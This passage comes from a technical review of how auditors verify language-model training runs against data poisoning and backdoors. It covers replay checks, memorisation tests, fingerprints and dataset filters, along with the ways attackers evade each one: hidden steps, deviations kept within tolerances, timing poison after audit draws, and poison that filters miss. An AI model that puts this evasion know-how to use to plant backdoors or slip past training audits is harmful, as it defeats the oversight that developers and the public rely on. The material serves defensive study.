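An auditor can also save work by recalculating only part of each update. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a method called Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which the auditor checks individual steps while training is still under way. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. The last one, the language-modelling head, gives every possible next token a score. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, freezes the earlier layers and calculates the update for the head alone, or for the head and a few layers before it. The step passes if

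‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε

where W stands for the updated weights of the replayed layers and ε is the tolerance. The auditor chooses ε by measuring the distances between honest runs and taking a value that most of them stay below.

Freezing the earlier layers for a single step does not change the head's update, because a step calculates all its changes from the same starting weights. The auditor still has to pass the batch through the whole network, but can skip most of the work of calculating changes to the earlier layers. In the best case, checking a step was three times as fast as training it, so an auditor could check up to three times as many steps for the same money.

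Seddik and colleagues tested the method on the fine-tuning of four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They poisoned 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of a batch to plant one of two backdoors. One made the model refuse legitimate requests when a trigger was present, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. The refusal trigger worked 16% to 56% of the time with 10% poison, depending on the model, and 69% to 88% of the time with 25%. The harmful-compliance backdoor was harder to plant, and worked only 17% to 61% of the time even with 75% poison.

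They then divided the distance between a dishonest trainer's weights and the auditor's by the same distance in an honest run. A ratio near 1 means the auditor can't detect the poison from this distance. When the auditor replayed only the head, the ratio rose clearly at 10% poison in three of the models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it did not rise until half the batch was poisoned, although replaying up to five more layers made lower rates detectable. The team reports these ratios instead of rates of detection and false rejection, so the results don't provide values for β and α.

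The lowest poisoning rate tested, 10% of a batch, is far higher than the rate in any one step when the poison is spread thinly. Each batch held 16,384 tokens, or about 128 examples of the maximum length, so 10% means about 13 poisoned examples in one step. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens. One such document makes up about 0.04% of a four-million-token batch, a share roughly 240 times smaller than 10%, and its effect on the update should be smaller by about the same factor. Detecting 10% poison is therefore weak evidence that the method could find 250 scattered documents, particularly as it failed to detect even 10% from the head of one model.

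The method did better against hidden steps, a danger that Berghoff had pointed out. In this test, the trainer reported one step but secretly ran up to three more on poisoned batches. The auditor could detect the deception in every case. With three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times that for a single poisoned step. The share of poison in the batches made little difference, because a whole extra update moves the weights much more than a few false examples do.

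When the auditor replays several steps in a row, its frozen layers fall behind the trainer's. In tests of one to four steps on Llama-3.2-1B, the poison became harder to detect as the replay grew longer. The trainer therefore has to provide the weights from immediately before and after each checked step, either live or from a very large archive.

Seddik and colleagues also assume that both parties have identical hardware, and they ran all their experiments on one type of processor. The method doesn't suit LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The team has not yet tested the method on larger models or on pretraining.

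### Setting limits on gradient differences

OVIG, the scheme of Su and colleagues, copes with different hardware by replaying a whole segment and then comparing gradients at the end:

1. The auditor replays the segment from its starting checkpoint. This gives two sets of final weights, the replayed ones and the reported ones.
2. For each set, the auditor calculates the gradient on the same declared batch.
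3. The auditor subtracts one gradient from the other, weight by weight, and records the size of each difference, both on its own and as a fraction of the larger value.
4. The auditor sorts the differences and reads off 23 percentiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value that 90% of the differences do not exceed.

The segment passes if, at every percentile p,

P(p) ≤ 3 × B(p)

where P(p) is the auditor's value and B(p) is the corresponding value from honest runs. The absolute and the relative differences each have their own set of limits, and exceeding any one of them is enough for rejection.

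Percentiles are useful because a single overall distance can hide large changes to a few weights among tiny changes to millions of others. Su and colleagues compare gradients because the optimizer may scale or clip an update, which can make tampering less visible in the weights.

To set the limits, they repeated honest training on ten types of graphics processor, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and took the largest difference they saw for each weight. Checking a random 200,000 of the 25 million weights gave almost the same percentiles as checking all of them, and cut the time to calculate them from 7.3 seconds to 0.04. Even with the tripled limits, a change of dataset could still cause false rejections. They also tried nine combinations of three processors, and none caused a false rejection.

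The limits come from early training, when honest differences are larger, so they may be looser than necessary later in the run, and an attacker could exploit that.

Su and colleagues tested detection on a language model with four billion weights, two classifiers and an image generator, usually training only a small part of each. They falsified 200 of 1,000 training segments by skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision or altering the inputs, sometimes by only one token. Segments were between one and 4,000 steps long. The check flagged all the falsified segments and none of the others.

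The one-step tests suggest that a carefully calibrated replay of single steps might detect doses of poison far below 10% of a batch. Skipping a tenth of the batch produced differences with a geometric mean of about 1,300 times the limit for one of the classifiers and higher for the other models. If the difference shrinks in proportion to the dose, a single document that makes up 0.04% of the batch would still produce a difference about five times the limit. This estimate extrapolates from small training jobs, and from skipped data to swapped data, so the true margin could be quite different.

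A contaminated step is harder to detect in a longer segment, because the noise has more time to grow while the amount of poison in that step stays the same. The reported tests do not establish whether the check could detect a single contaminated step among 2,000. Suppose an attacker scatters 250 documents over a million steps, and the record has 500 segments of 2,000 steps each. About 200 segments will be contaminated, most of them in only one step. An auditor who replays 25 segments will choose about ten contaminated ones, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the check can detect one contaminated step in a long segment.

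### An attacker who stays within the limits

Su and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows OVIG's limits and keeps each deviation within them. The attacker tried to change a model's answers to 100 examples, chosen because the model's top two answers were nearly tied. Without any check, the attack changed 86% of the language model's answers and all of the two classifiers' answers. When the attacker stayed within the limits, the attack changed none.

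The test let deviations add up over only 100 training steps. For the median example in the language model, they closed about 0.0014% of the gap between the model's first and second choices. At that rate, they would close about 14% of the gap in a million steps and all of it in about seven million. This is a rough estimate, because later training might undo part of the push or the attacker might find a more efficient target. OVIG judges each segment separately, and a test that pools segments could add protection against a steady push.

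The team then tested the same attack against a check modelled on Proof-of-Learning, which compares the weights using a single overall distance. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Steps in a segment | Language model (Qwen3-4B) | Text classifier (BERT-large) | Image classifier (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
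| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

A longer segment needs a looser tolerance to avoid rejecting honest runs, and the attacker exploits that looser tolerance. The attack failed against OVIG at every segment length in the table. This result comes from the designers' own tests and doesn't show how deviations would build up across hundreds of long segments.

Su and colleagues claim to catch only "gradient-visible" deviations, those that noticeably change the gradient of the trained weights. For small changes,

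difference in gradient ≈ H × difference in weights

where H is a matrix that describes how the loss curves on the batch used for the check. If the weights move in a direction in which H is nearly zero, the gradient hardly changes and the segment passes. A backdoor might partly escape in this way. Its trigger is unlikely to appear in the declared batch, so the altered weights may have little effect on how the model processes that batch. The attack on nearly tied examples doesn't test this possibility. An auditor could compare the weights as well, since the replay produces them anyway. Attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state are also outside the scheme's scope.

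Su and colleagues' figure of 14.3% added computation applies to a modelled run of a million steps in which a committee of five replays 5% of the segments, each 2,000 steps long. It excludes the computation needed to set the limits. With one-step segments, the same audit rate would raise the total computation to 16.5 times that of training alone, because the committee would spend so much time loading and authenticating checkpoints. The trainer would also have to store 90.6 tebibytes instead of 46.5 gibibytes.

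Even the smaller storage figure is low for a real model, because the modelled run trained only 25 million weights with an optimizer that keeps no state. If the trainer updated all four billion weights and kept two running averages for each, a checkpoint would be about 48 gigabytes and 500 checkpoints about 24 terabytes. Short segments are best for finding thinly spread poison, but they also require the most storage.

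A trainer that can repeat training exactly on its own machines might avoid most of this storage. It could save a full checkpoint every 2,000 steps and only fingerprints of the weights for the steps in between. When the auditor chose a step, the trainer could regenerate the weights before and after it and show that they matched the fingerprints. The auditor would then replay only that step on different hardware, which would add little noise.

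### When more replays do not help

More replays can't make up for a tolerance too loose to reveal the poison. Alimoğlu found a similar problem in checking AI workflows that combine language models, searches and other tools. These experiments did not involve training, but the verifier also had to decide how much honest variation to accept.

In this scheme, a verifier repeats a task several times and measures how far the new answers are from the claimed one. The claim passes if the median distance is below a threshold. Alimoğlu first set a fixed threshold, using answers to the same question as honest examples and answers to different questions as false ones. On new questions, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 false pairs.

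The threshold failed when the false answers were more plausible. With five repetitions, 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the right question passed. Repeating the task more often gives a more precise estimate of the distance, but if the true distance is below the threshold, the fabrication will still pass. The same caution applies to replay checks that have proved themselves only against trainers who poison or skip a tenth of a batch. (Pooled tests are an exception.)

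Alimoğlu then calculated a separate threshold for each claim from the variation among the repeated answers. This caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and rejected none of the 15 honest claims. The best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest claims caught only nine. With three repetitions instead of five to measure the variation, the method rejected three of the 15 honest claims. The method caught 11 of 15 fabrications that an attacker had designed to pass.

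A training auditor could do something similar by replaying each chosen segment several times on different processors and setting the tolerance from the spread of the results. This would also address Fang and colleagues' objection that one fixed tolerance doesn't suit a whole run. But the extra replays reduce coverage. With 100 replays, an auditor could check 100 segments once or 20 segments five times. If ten of a run's 1,000 segments are contaminated, checking 20 instead of 100 lowers the chance of choosing at least one contaminated segment from about 65% to 18%. The repetition is therefore worthwhile only if it raises detection power roughly fivefold or more.

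## Cheap signals that cover the whole run

An auditor who relies on replay alone leaves most of a large run unchecked. The auditor can instead use a little compute to check every segment, then replay the segments that look wrong. Choi and colleagues laid the groundwork for this approach in 2023 with their work on Proof-of-Training-Data, their name for the problem of how a trainer can convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights.

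### Memorisation scores

A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never processed. To measure this advantage, Choi and colleagues use a validation set, which is text from the same source that the trainer leaves out of training. The memorisation of an example d by a model with weights W is

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

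and its change over segment i is

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

where W_{i−1} and W_i are the checkpoints before and after the segment. Suppose the validation loss falls from 3.25 to 3.20 over a segment, while the loss on one example falls from 3.24 to 3.00. The example's memorisation rises from 0.01 to 0.20, so Δ is 0.19, which suggests that the model trained on it during that segment.

The main experiment used GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The run lasted 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, and checkpoints every 1,000 steps divided it into 18 segments. On average, the model's memorisation of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern was clearer in larger models. In a Pythia model with 70 million weights, it became faint near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, but in one with a billion weights it stayed clear throughout.

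The same scores limit how much of the declared data the trainer can have skipped. The auditor finds the value of Δ that only the lowest 10% of validation examples fall below. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so about 10% of them will also fall below this value. If the trainer skipped a share κ of the segment, at least 0.1κ of the declared examples should therefore lie below it, which gives

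κ ≤ (share of declared examples below the value) / 0.1

If 0.5% of the declared examples lie below the value, the trainer skipped at most about 5% of them. In the GPT-2 tests, this estimate consistently distinguished complete segments from those missing as little as 5% of their data. Because the estimate is an upper limit, a high one doesn't prove that data is missing and is only a reason to replay the segment. For the smallest Pythia model, the limit was too loose to be useful.

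### Data order and weight changes

Memorisation scores would be weak evidence if a trainer could choose the declared data and their order after training. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the dataset itself:

seed = H(H(d_1), H(d_2), …, H(d_a), r)

Here H is a hash function, d_1 to d_a are the items in the dataset, and r is a number that lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. The seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and the choice of validation examples. Changing one letter in one item produces an unrelated order. A trainer who edited the dataset after training would have to declare an order that the model never followed, and the memorisation peaks would not match it.

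To test the order, the auditor counts how many of a segment's examples have a Δ above the median for the whole training set. In an unrelated order, about half would. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability of a count at least that high in an unrelated order is about 0.004%.

The rule also takes away a poisoner's control over timing, because declared poison lands in random steps. This hinders the poisoner only a little, since random placement worked best in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. The rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

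The auditor can also plot how far the weights moved in each segment, ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖. Choi and colleagues simulated a trainer who joined the records of two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, which would let the trainer hide the second run's early data. The plot jumped at the join, and the model after it showed no memorisation of the earlier declared segments. A trainer can smooth the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, each a weighted average of the checkpoints on either side of the jump, and can choose them so that the validation loss looks normal. But these checkpoints lacked the usual memorisation peaks because no training produced them.

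### Data the auditor does not know about

Secretly added data are a harder problem. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on extra data in a single segment, which was the first, tenth or last. The extra data amounted to 50% of the segment when they came from the same web text as the rest, and 5% when they came from GitHub, a code-sharing website.

The memorisation test showed no difference in either case. An auditor can calculate a loss only for text they have, and the model had still trained on all the declared text, so the declared examples looked normal. But the weight-change plot spiked at the altered segment, and replaying that segment confirmed the additions. In a similar test on the smallest Pythia model, where the extra data made up about 3% of a segment, the plot spiked when the attack came in the middle of training.

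These additions were much larger than a poisoner needs. Five per cent of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents containing about 420,000 tokens. Even if an attacker put all of those documents into one segment, they would make up less than 0.1% of it.

An attacker can also remove one declared example for every poisoned one added. This keeps the amount of training constant, which suppresses the spike, but it leaves declared data missing from the run, which the skipped-data test is designed to detect. In the complaints example, one swap in a segment of 1,000 complaints makes the missing share 0.1%, a fiftieth of the smallest share in the GPT-2 tests. An auditor who samples 1% of the segment has only a 1% chance of even picking the missing complaint.

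Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. They also warn that a trainer might hide a large weight change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

Later tests support their caution. *Training Witnesses* reports that their memorisation test could not reliably detect added sequences. Su and colleagues tried it and two other baselines against their own attack on nearly tied answers, which got past each baseline in at least one setting.

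### Screening followed by replay

Choi and colleagues combine their tests into one procedure:

1. The auditor confirms that the last checkpoint is the delivered model, then recalculates the seed, the initial weights and the data order from the dataset.
2. For every segment, the auditor uses a 1% sample of the data to test the order and to estimate how much the trainer skipped.
3. The auditor checks that the validation loss changes smoothly and that the weights moved about as far as in nearby segments.
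4. The auditor replays the segments that fail a check, together with some chosen at random.

The random replays are needed because a trainer who adds data to every segment increases the weight change in all of them, so no segment stands out on the plot.

Screening takes little compute because the auditor only has to run the model, without updating it. For each segment, the auditor calculates losses for 1% of its data at two checkpoints, for an equal number of validation examples, and for an equal number of examples from the whole training set. This takes as much compute as running the model once on 4% of the data. Running a model takes about a third as much compute as training it, so screening uses about 1.3% of the compute used for training, not counting replays. In a run of 1,000 segments, replaying about 13 segments would take the same amount of compute.

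The number of replays depends on the thresholds, and Choi and colleagues leave the best way to set them to later work. Honest runs sometimes have sudden jumps in loss, which a comparison with nearby segments could flag as tampering. Replay can clear these false alarms. Seddik and colleagues list tolerance of harmless loss jumps among the advantages of their step-by-step check.

The combination also comes up in discussions of arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists memorisation tests and partial replay together as ways to confirm a country's account of a training run. It suggests running them in a data centre that both sides trust, since the auditor needs access to confidential data and weights.

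### Statistics from every step

Brief events can go unnoticed within a segment, so Nguyen and colleagues collect statistics at every step. In their framework, SciCheck, the trainer reports at least 14 numbers per step, including the loss, the length of the gradient, the distance the weights moved and the share of positive gradient entries. The auditor trains a separate reference model with the same settings and records the same numbers.

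The auditor then trains a judge model on the reference record. This is a neural network that learns what normal sequences of these statistics look like and gives each step in the trainer's record an anomaly score. The run fails if more than 30% of its steps score above a threshold. It also fails if more than 5% of its steps nearly duplicate the step one epoch earlier, an epoch being one pass through the data. Another check uses the effective signal, which measures how consistently the entries of a gradient point the same way:

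effective signal = mean² / (mean² + standard deviation²)

If an attacker reverses the sign of a share s of the entries, the effective signal falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its value without the attack. Reversing 10% leaves 64%, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. The run fails if its average is below 40% of the reference run's.

As a second layer, the auditor replays k randomly chosen segments. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, the chance of detection is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. For a run with a tenth of its segments fabricated, 29 replays give at least a 95% chance of detection.

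Nguyen and colleagues tested both layers on 2,700 runs, using three types of network with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The dishonest trainers reversed gradient signs, corrupted part of the training data or fabricated part of the run. Almost all the detections came from replaying ten segments, which rejected every run with reversed signs or corrupted data and most of the fabricated ones. For the image classifier, the replays alone gave slightly better results than the full system, because the effective-signal check added false rejections.

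The effective-signal check caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs reversed. At 10%, it caught none of the runs for two types of network and 29% for the image classifier. The judge model rejected almost nothing at its original settings, but it scored corrupted runs higher than honest ones in 98% of comparisons for one network and 100% for another. However, the trainer corrupted at least a tenth of the data in each of these corrupted runs.

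Recalibrating the thresholds for each type of network improved the statistical layer, but not enough to replace replay. Nguyen and colleagues score detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false rejections. The recalibrated layer scored between 0.43 and 0.61, compared with 0.40 for rejecting every run. It also rejected 5% to 10% of honest runs in the test group.

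Its rules are poorly suited to detecting brief or thinly spread poisoning. If 250 steps out of a million contain poison, the judge model could flag every one of them and the run would still be far below both the 30% limit and the recalibrated limits of 8% to 17%. The scores might be more useful for choosing which steps to replay, but Nguyen and colleagues choose segments uniformly at random.

A more basic problem is that the trainer supplies the statistics. No detector in the study did much better than chance at telling honest runs from fabricated ones, which reused genuine statistics with a little added noise. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that defeated an ownership check based only on such statistics, assuming the forger had the training data. Nguyen and colleagues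 suggest that the auditor recalculate the statistics whenever it replays a segment and compare them with the trainer's figures.

The statistical layer takes a lot of compute too, because the reference model needs a full training run of its own. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once. The ten replays took less than 1.5 seconds per run.

### Drawing segments one epoch at a time

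Nguyen and colleagues also try to reduce storage. The trainer commits to the checkpoints at the end of each epoch. A random draw then selects which of that epoch's segments to keep, and the trainer deletes the rest. In their tests, this reduced peak storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping every checkpoint would require.

The weakness is that a trainer who knows how many segments the auditor will choose can tell when the checking is over. Suppose the auditor chooses ten segments at random from a run of 25 epochs and announces each epoch's choices when that epoch ends. On average, the last 9% of the run, or a little over two epochs, comes after the tenth segment and is unprotected. In about two-thirds of runs, the auditor will have announced all ten choices before the last epoch begins.

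A patient attacker can exploit this without risk. The attacker trains honestly, counts the draws, and adds poison only if the tenth appears early enough. Otherwise, the attacker tries again another time. The formula 1 − (1 − s)^k no longer applies, because the attacker chooses the false segments after learning where the checks fall. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, and their simulated cheats ignored the draws.

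Their remedy is to give every segment the same independent chance of selection, equal to the planned number of checks divided by the number of segments. An attacker who knows ten past selections then learns nothing about the next epoch, and poisoning the last segment is as risky for the attacker as poisoning the first. The number of replays varies from run to run, typically between about 7 and 13 when the average is 10, so the auditor needs some spare budget.

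With independent selection, the trainer learns at once if the draw after an epoch includes a contaminated segment, and could then abandon the run, blame a technical fault and start again. The auditor should therefore require a record of abandoned runs and replay the segments already drawn from them. Su and colleagues avoid giving this early warning by drawing segments only after the trainer has committed to the entire run, but the trainer must then store the evidence for every segment until the end.

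### A fingerprint at every update

*Training Witnesses* describes a cheap record that covers every step without trying to judge which steps look suspicious. After each update, a program multiplies each matrix of weights θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q:

r = θQ

The result r is much smaller than θ, and the program hashes it into a signed chain. The fingerprint at the end of one update has to match the one at the start of the next, so a trainer cannot easily make an unrecorded change between updates. A change could in principle leave r the same, but the paper proves that such a change would almost certainly have to alter more than a few weights.

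In one test, an attacker who knew Q tried to alter a finished model with 100 million weights without changing the fingerprint. The attacker only made changes in directions that should leave r the same, but rounding errors still revealed every reported attempt.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that an update used the declared data, so the system also replays about 1% of the updates to check. The paper reports near-certain detection at every dose that earlier research had found effective, but its tests scattered the altered data evenly over the run. If each replay is perfectly reliable, the chance of finding poison is 92% for 250 contaminated steps, 39% for 50 and only 4% for four. Souly and colleagues needed only four contaminated steps to create a strong backdoor when they filled whole batches with poison.

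For a model with two billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines, and the paper assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program. That is a strong assumption if the attacker is an insider with full control of those machines.

### Watching the model's internal signals

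Other detectors examine activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. These detectors look for unusual behaviour in the model rather than a mismatch with the record, so they might also detect declared poison, which replay reproduces and therefore misses.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such detector on eight backdoored language models. For a backdoor triggered by Harry Potter, the test prompts formed 518 groups of ten, and only one group was about Harry Potter. The detector gave each group an anomaly score. The Harry Potter group's score rose into the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, while the backdoor was still unstable and often misfired on other prompts.

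Computing a score like this on checkpoints could give an early warning. But the auditor would need to include the trigger among the test prompts without knowing what it is. A broad set of prompts might include a common topic such as Harry Potter, but probably not a random string of symbols. The models in this test also trained specifically on the backdoor, so poison scattered thinly through ordinary text would probably raise the score much more slowly.

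*Watch the Weights* (2025) includes a case study of activation-based methods on another poisoned model, which refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The comparison used 313 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one of similar grammar. These methods ran into difficulties even with such well-matched prompts, and the paper warns that real data would be noisier and more varied.

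### Concentrated and spread poison

Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how the attacker distributes the poison. Suppose an auditor can replay only 50 of a run's 1,000 segments, and replaying a contaminated segment always exposes the poison. The auditor could choose all 50 at random, or choose the 25 that screening ranks as most suspicious and another 25 at random.

If the attacker contaminates only one segment, screening raises the chance of finding it from 5% to 100% if that segment always ranks in the top 25, but lowers the chance to 2.6% if it never does. With ten contaminated segments, screening that ranks none of them in the top 25 lowers the chance of finding at least one from 40% to 23%. Screening can therefore help most when the poison is concentrated in a few segments, because random sampling is least likely to find it then.

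Existing signals may not be sensitive enough to provide this benefit in a large run. If a run of 3.75 million steps has 1,000 segments, four fully poisoned steps make up about 0.1% of one segment. The weight-change plot has been shown to work only on additions of about 3% or more. Statistics from individual steps are more promising, because an entirely poisoned batch will probably have an unusual loss or gradient. However, they help only if the attacker can't falsify them.

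Screening adds little when poison is spread widely, because random replays will almost certainly include several contaminated segments anyway. It is harder to detect a single poisoned document within a segment, and cheap signals are worse at this than replay because they include the ordinary variation between batches. Averaging the signals over the whole run would reduce this variation, but the auditor would need to know what the average should be for an honest run. An auditor who is mainly worried about spread poison should therefore spend the money on shorter segments and tighter tolerances instead.

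## Inspecting the data itself

Since replay can't expose declared poison, the auditor has to look for it in the dataset, and reading a random sample rarely works. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An auditor who reads a million documents at random has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 22%

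of coming across at least one. At a minute per document, this would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A 95% chance would require about 12 million documents, or a century of work, and the reader would still have to recognise the poison on sight.

How easily a reader can find the poison depends on its share of the dataset. Spreading it over more training steps makes no difference, because the reader can ignore the order of training.

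Software can read every document, but it misclassifies some. Suppose a corpus of about a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and ten million clean ones. Deleting every flagged document would remove only about 1% of the data, but the auditor could learn almost nothing from the flags about whether an attack took place.

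An attacker can also compensate for a filter by planting more poison. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. For 250 documents to survive, the attacker has to plant 250,000, which is only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a very large model. This calculation assumes that the filter misses poison at random. An attacker who finds a kind of poison that the filter always misses needs to plant only 250 documents, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret.

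### Word counts and language-model reviewers

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset, then flags documents containing words that are unusually common in the suspect dataset. It removes individual documents but needs the whole dataset to make the comparison. The filter works less well when poisoned documents are spread thinly, because a trigger word that occurs 250 times in a billion documents is hard to distinguish from the many names and misspellings that are just as rare.

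A language-model reviewer reads documents and judges whether they look suspicious. If it judges each document separately, spreading the poison thinly doesn't make a poisoned document harder to recognise, but it does produce more false alarms for each one found. Some reviewers first read a sample to work out which themes to look for. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including one.

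In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on poison with no visible sign of its purpose. It consisted of short, ordinary answers to general requests, but models trained on it came to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The team asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the target, which models trained on clean answers almost never did.

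The main tests compared six treatments of the data. One, the control, removed a random 10% of the answers. The word filter and the reviewer each had a basic version and an "oracle" version. The oracle filter used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference, and the oracle reviewer received a full description of the attack, including the target. In the sixth treatment, another model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on the treated data.

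| Treatment | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word filter, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word filter, oracle | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Reviewer, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Reviewer, oracle | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The filters and reviewers flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, no higher than the rate at which the basic versions flagged clean ones. The basic versions had caught every example of an older attack that used an odd trigger word, so poor design alone does not explain the misses. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success on this model by more than half for three of the four targets, although Draganov and colleagues describe its benefit as marginal. On the larger GPT-4.1, the reductions were mostly smaller.

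We can learn little from these results about thinly spread poison, because every answer in the main datasets was poisoned. When the team mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. The team's result suggests that a few hundred such answers among a billion documents would do nothing. The danger is greater for a company that buys a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier. The team also planted a backdoor using a dataset that was half clean, and neither the oracle reviewer nor paraphrasing stopped it.

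### Outliers in a model's representations

A network turns each example into a list of numbers, called its representation, and examples that it treats alike get similar lists. Poisoned examples that teach the same behaviour may therefore lie close together. Activation clustering splits the examples in each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the representations vary most and flags the examples that lie far along it. SPECTRE first estimates how clean examples vary, using a method that a minority of poisoned examples can't easily distort, and then flags outliers.

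All three methods analyze examples as a group, so they can detect poison only if there is enough of it to form a visible group. Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents in a billion would hardly change the average or the direction of greatest variation.

Even plentiful poison can be hard to find this way. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied an attack that changed only labels, altering 1,500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. When the attack was designed to make the model label triggered pictures of dogs as cats, nearly a quarter of the images labelled "cat" were poison. After SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, the retrained model still gave the attacker's answer 51% of the time, down from 95%. In a version with trucks and deer, the same procedure cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 1%.

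SPECTRE searches the representations of a model that has trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam argue that these representations are poorly suited to finding poison, because training has already fitted them to those labels. They tested a check that compares each image's label with the labels of the most similar images. With the poisoned model's representations, the check scored a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With representations from DINOv2, a public image model that had never trained on these labels, it did so 97% of the time. A related check compares each image with the average of its class. Using DINOv2, it deleted only 2,728 images and cut the dog attack's success rate to 24%.

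They then simulated an attacker who knew which check the auditor would run and chose labels that would pass it. Changing to the other check did not help:

| Check the attacker prepared for | Attack success, auditor uses the same check | Attack success, auditor uses the other check |
|---|---|---|
| Similar images | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Class averages | 24.2% | 22.2% |

The difference in the lower row is too small to distinguish from chance with three training runs. In that case the other check found 45% of the poison instead of 28%, but the retrained model was hardly any safer. The amount of poison a detector finds may therefore be a poor basis for choosing one.

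The audit still helped, because the attacker had to give up most of the attack's strength to hide it. Deleting suspicious images lowered the attack's success rate by only four or five percentage points, which implies that without any deletion the hidden attacks worked at most about 30% of the time, compared with 95% for the original.

Representations from an independent model are not always better. Activation clustering depends on the cluster that forms once a model has learned the trigger, and a model that never trained on the poison has no such cluster. When Dey and Islam switched to DINOv2, the chance that activation clustering ranked a poisoned image above a clean one within the "cat" class fell from 90% to 12%. The same problem may have affected another test, in which Draganov and colleagues ran four outlier detectors on representations from an independent text model and the attack still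 succeeded 30% to 82% of the time. Those detectors also had no clean majority to compare the poison with. They might do better with mostly clean data and representations from a model trained on the poison, though nobody has shown that they would find a few hundred poisoned documents in a very large dataset.

### Similarity to known poison

If an investigator has already confirmed a few poisoned examples, software can look for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, developed such a method for images. It uses a network that places similar images close together, trained on a separate collection. The auditor supplies a small set of verified examples, some clean and some poisoned. Each remaining image x then gets the score

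score(x) = Σ_poisoned exp(τ · sim(x, j)) / Σ_all exp(τ · sim(x, j))

where sim(x, j) measures how similar x is to the verified example j, and τ sets how strongly the closest examples dominate. The upper sum covers the verified poison and the lower one covers all the verified examples. The method deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5, meaning that verified poison carries at least half of the total weight.

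For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues used 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned. The attacks aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. The method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average in every setting, while deleting no more than 2% of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method found only about half of the poison, but removing that half reduced the attack's success from 30% to 10%. Four backdoor attacks were harder to stop and still worked 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90%.

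The method scores each image separately, so it can detect poison that resembles the known examples, however rare it is. But finding those first examples is much harder when poison is rare. In CIFAR-10, where 1% of the images were poisoned, an inspector who recognised poison reliably would need to check about 200 images to find two poisoned ones. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the inspector would need to check about eight million documents to find two. Real inspectors are less reliable. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this general type.

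The method also did worse when the clean examples were picked at random instead of two from each class. It needed about five verified poisons to find a similar amount of poison, and it deleted several times as many clean images. An attacker could also make the poisoned examples less alike. The tests cover only images, so it is unknown whether a similar method would work on text.

### Tracing behaviour and auditing the whole job

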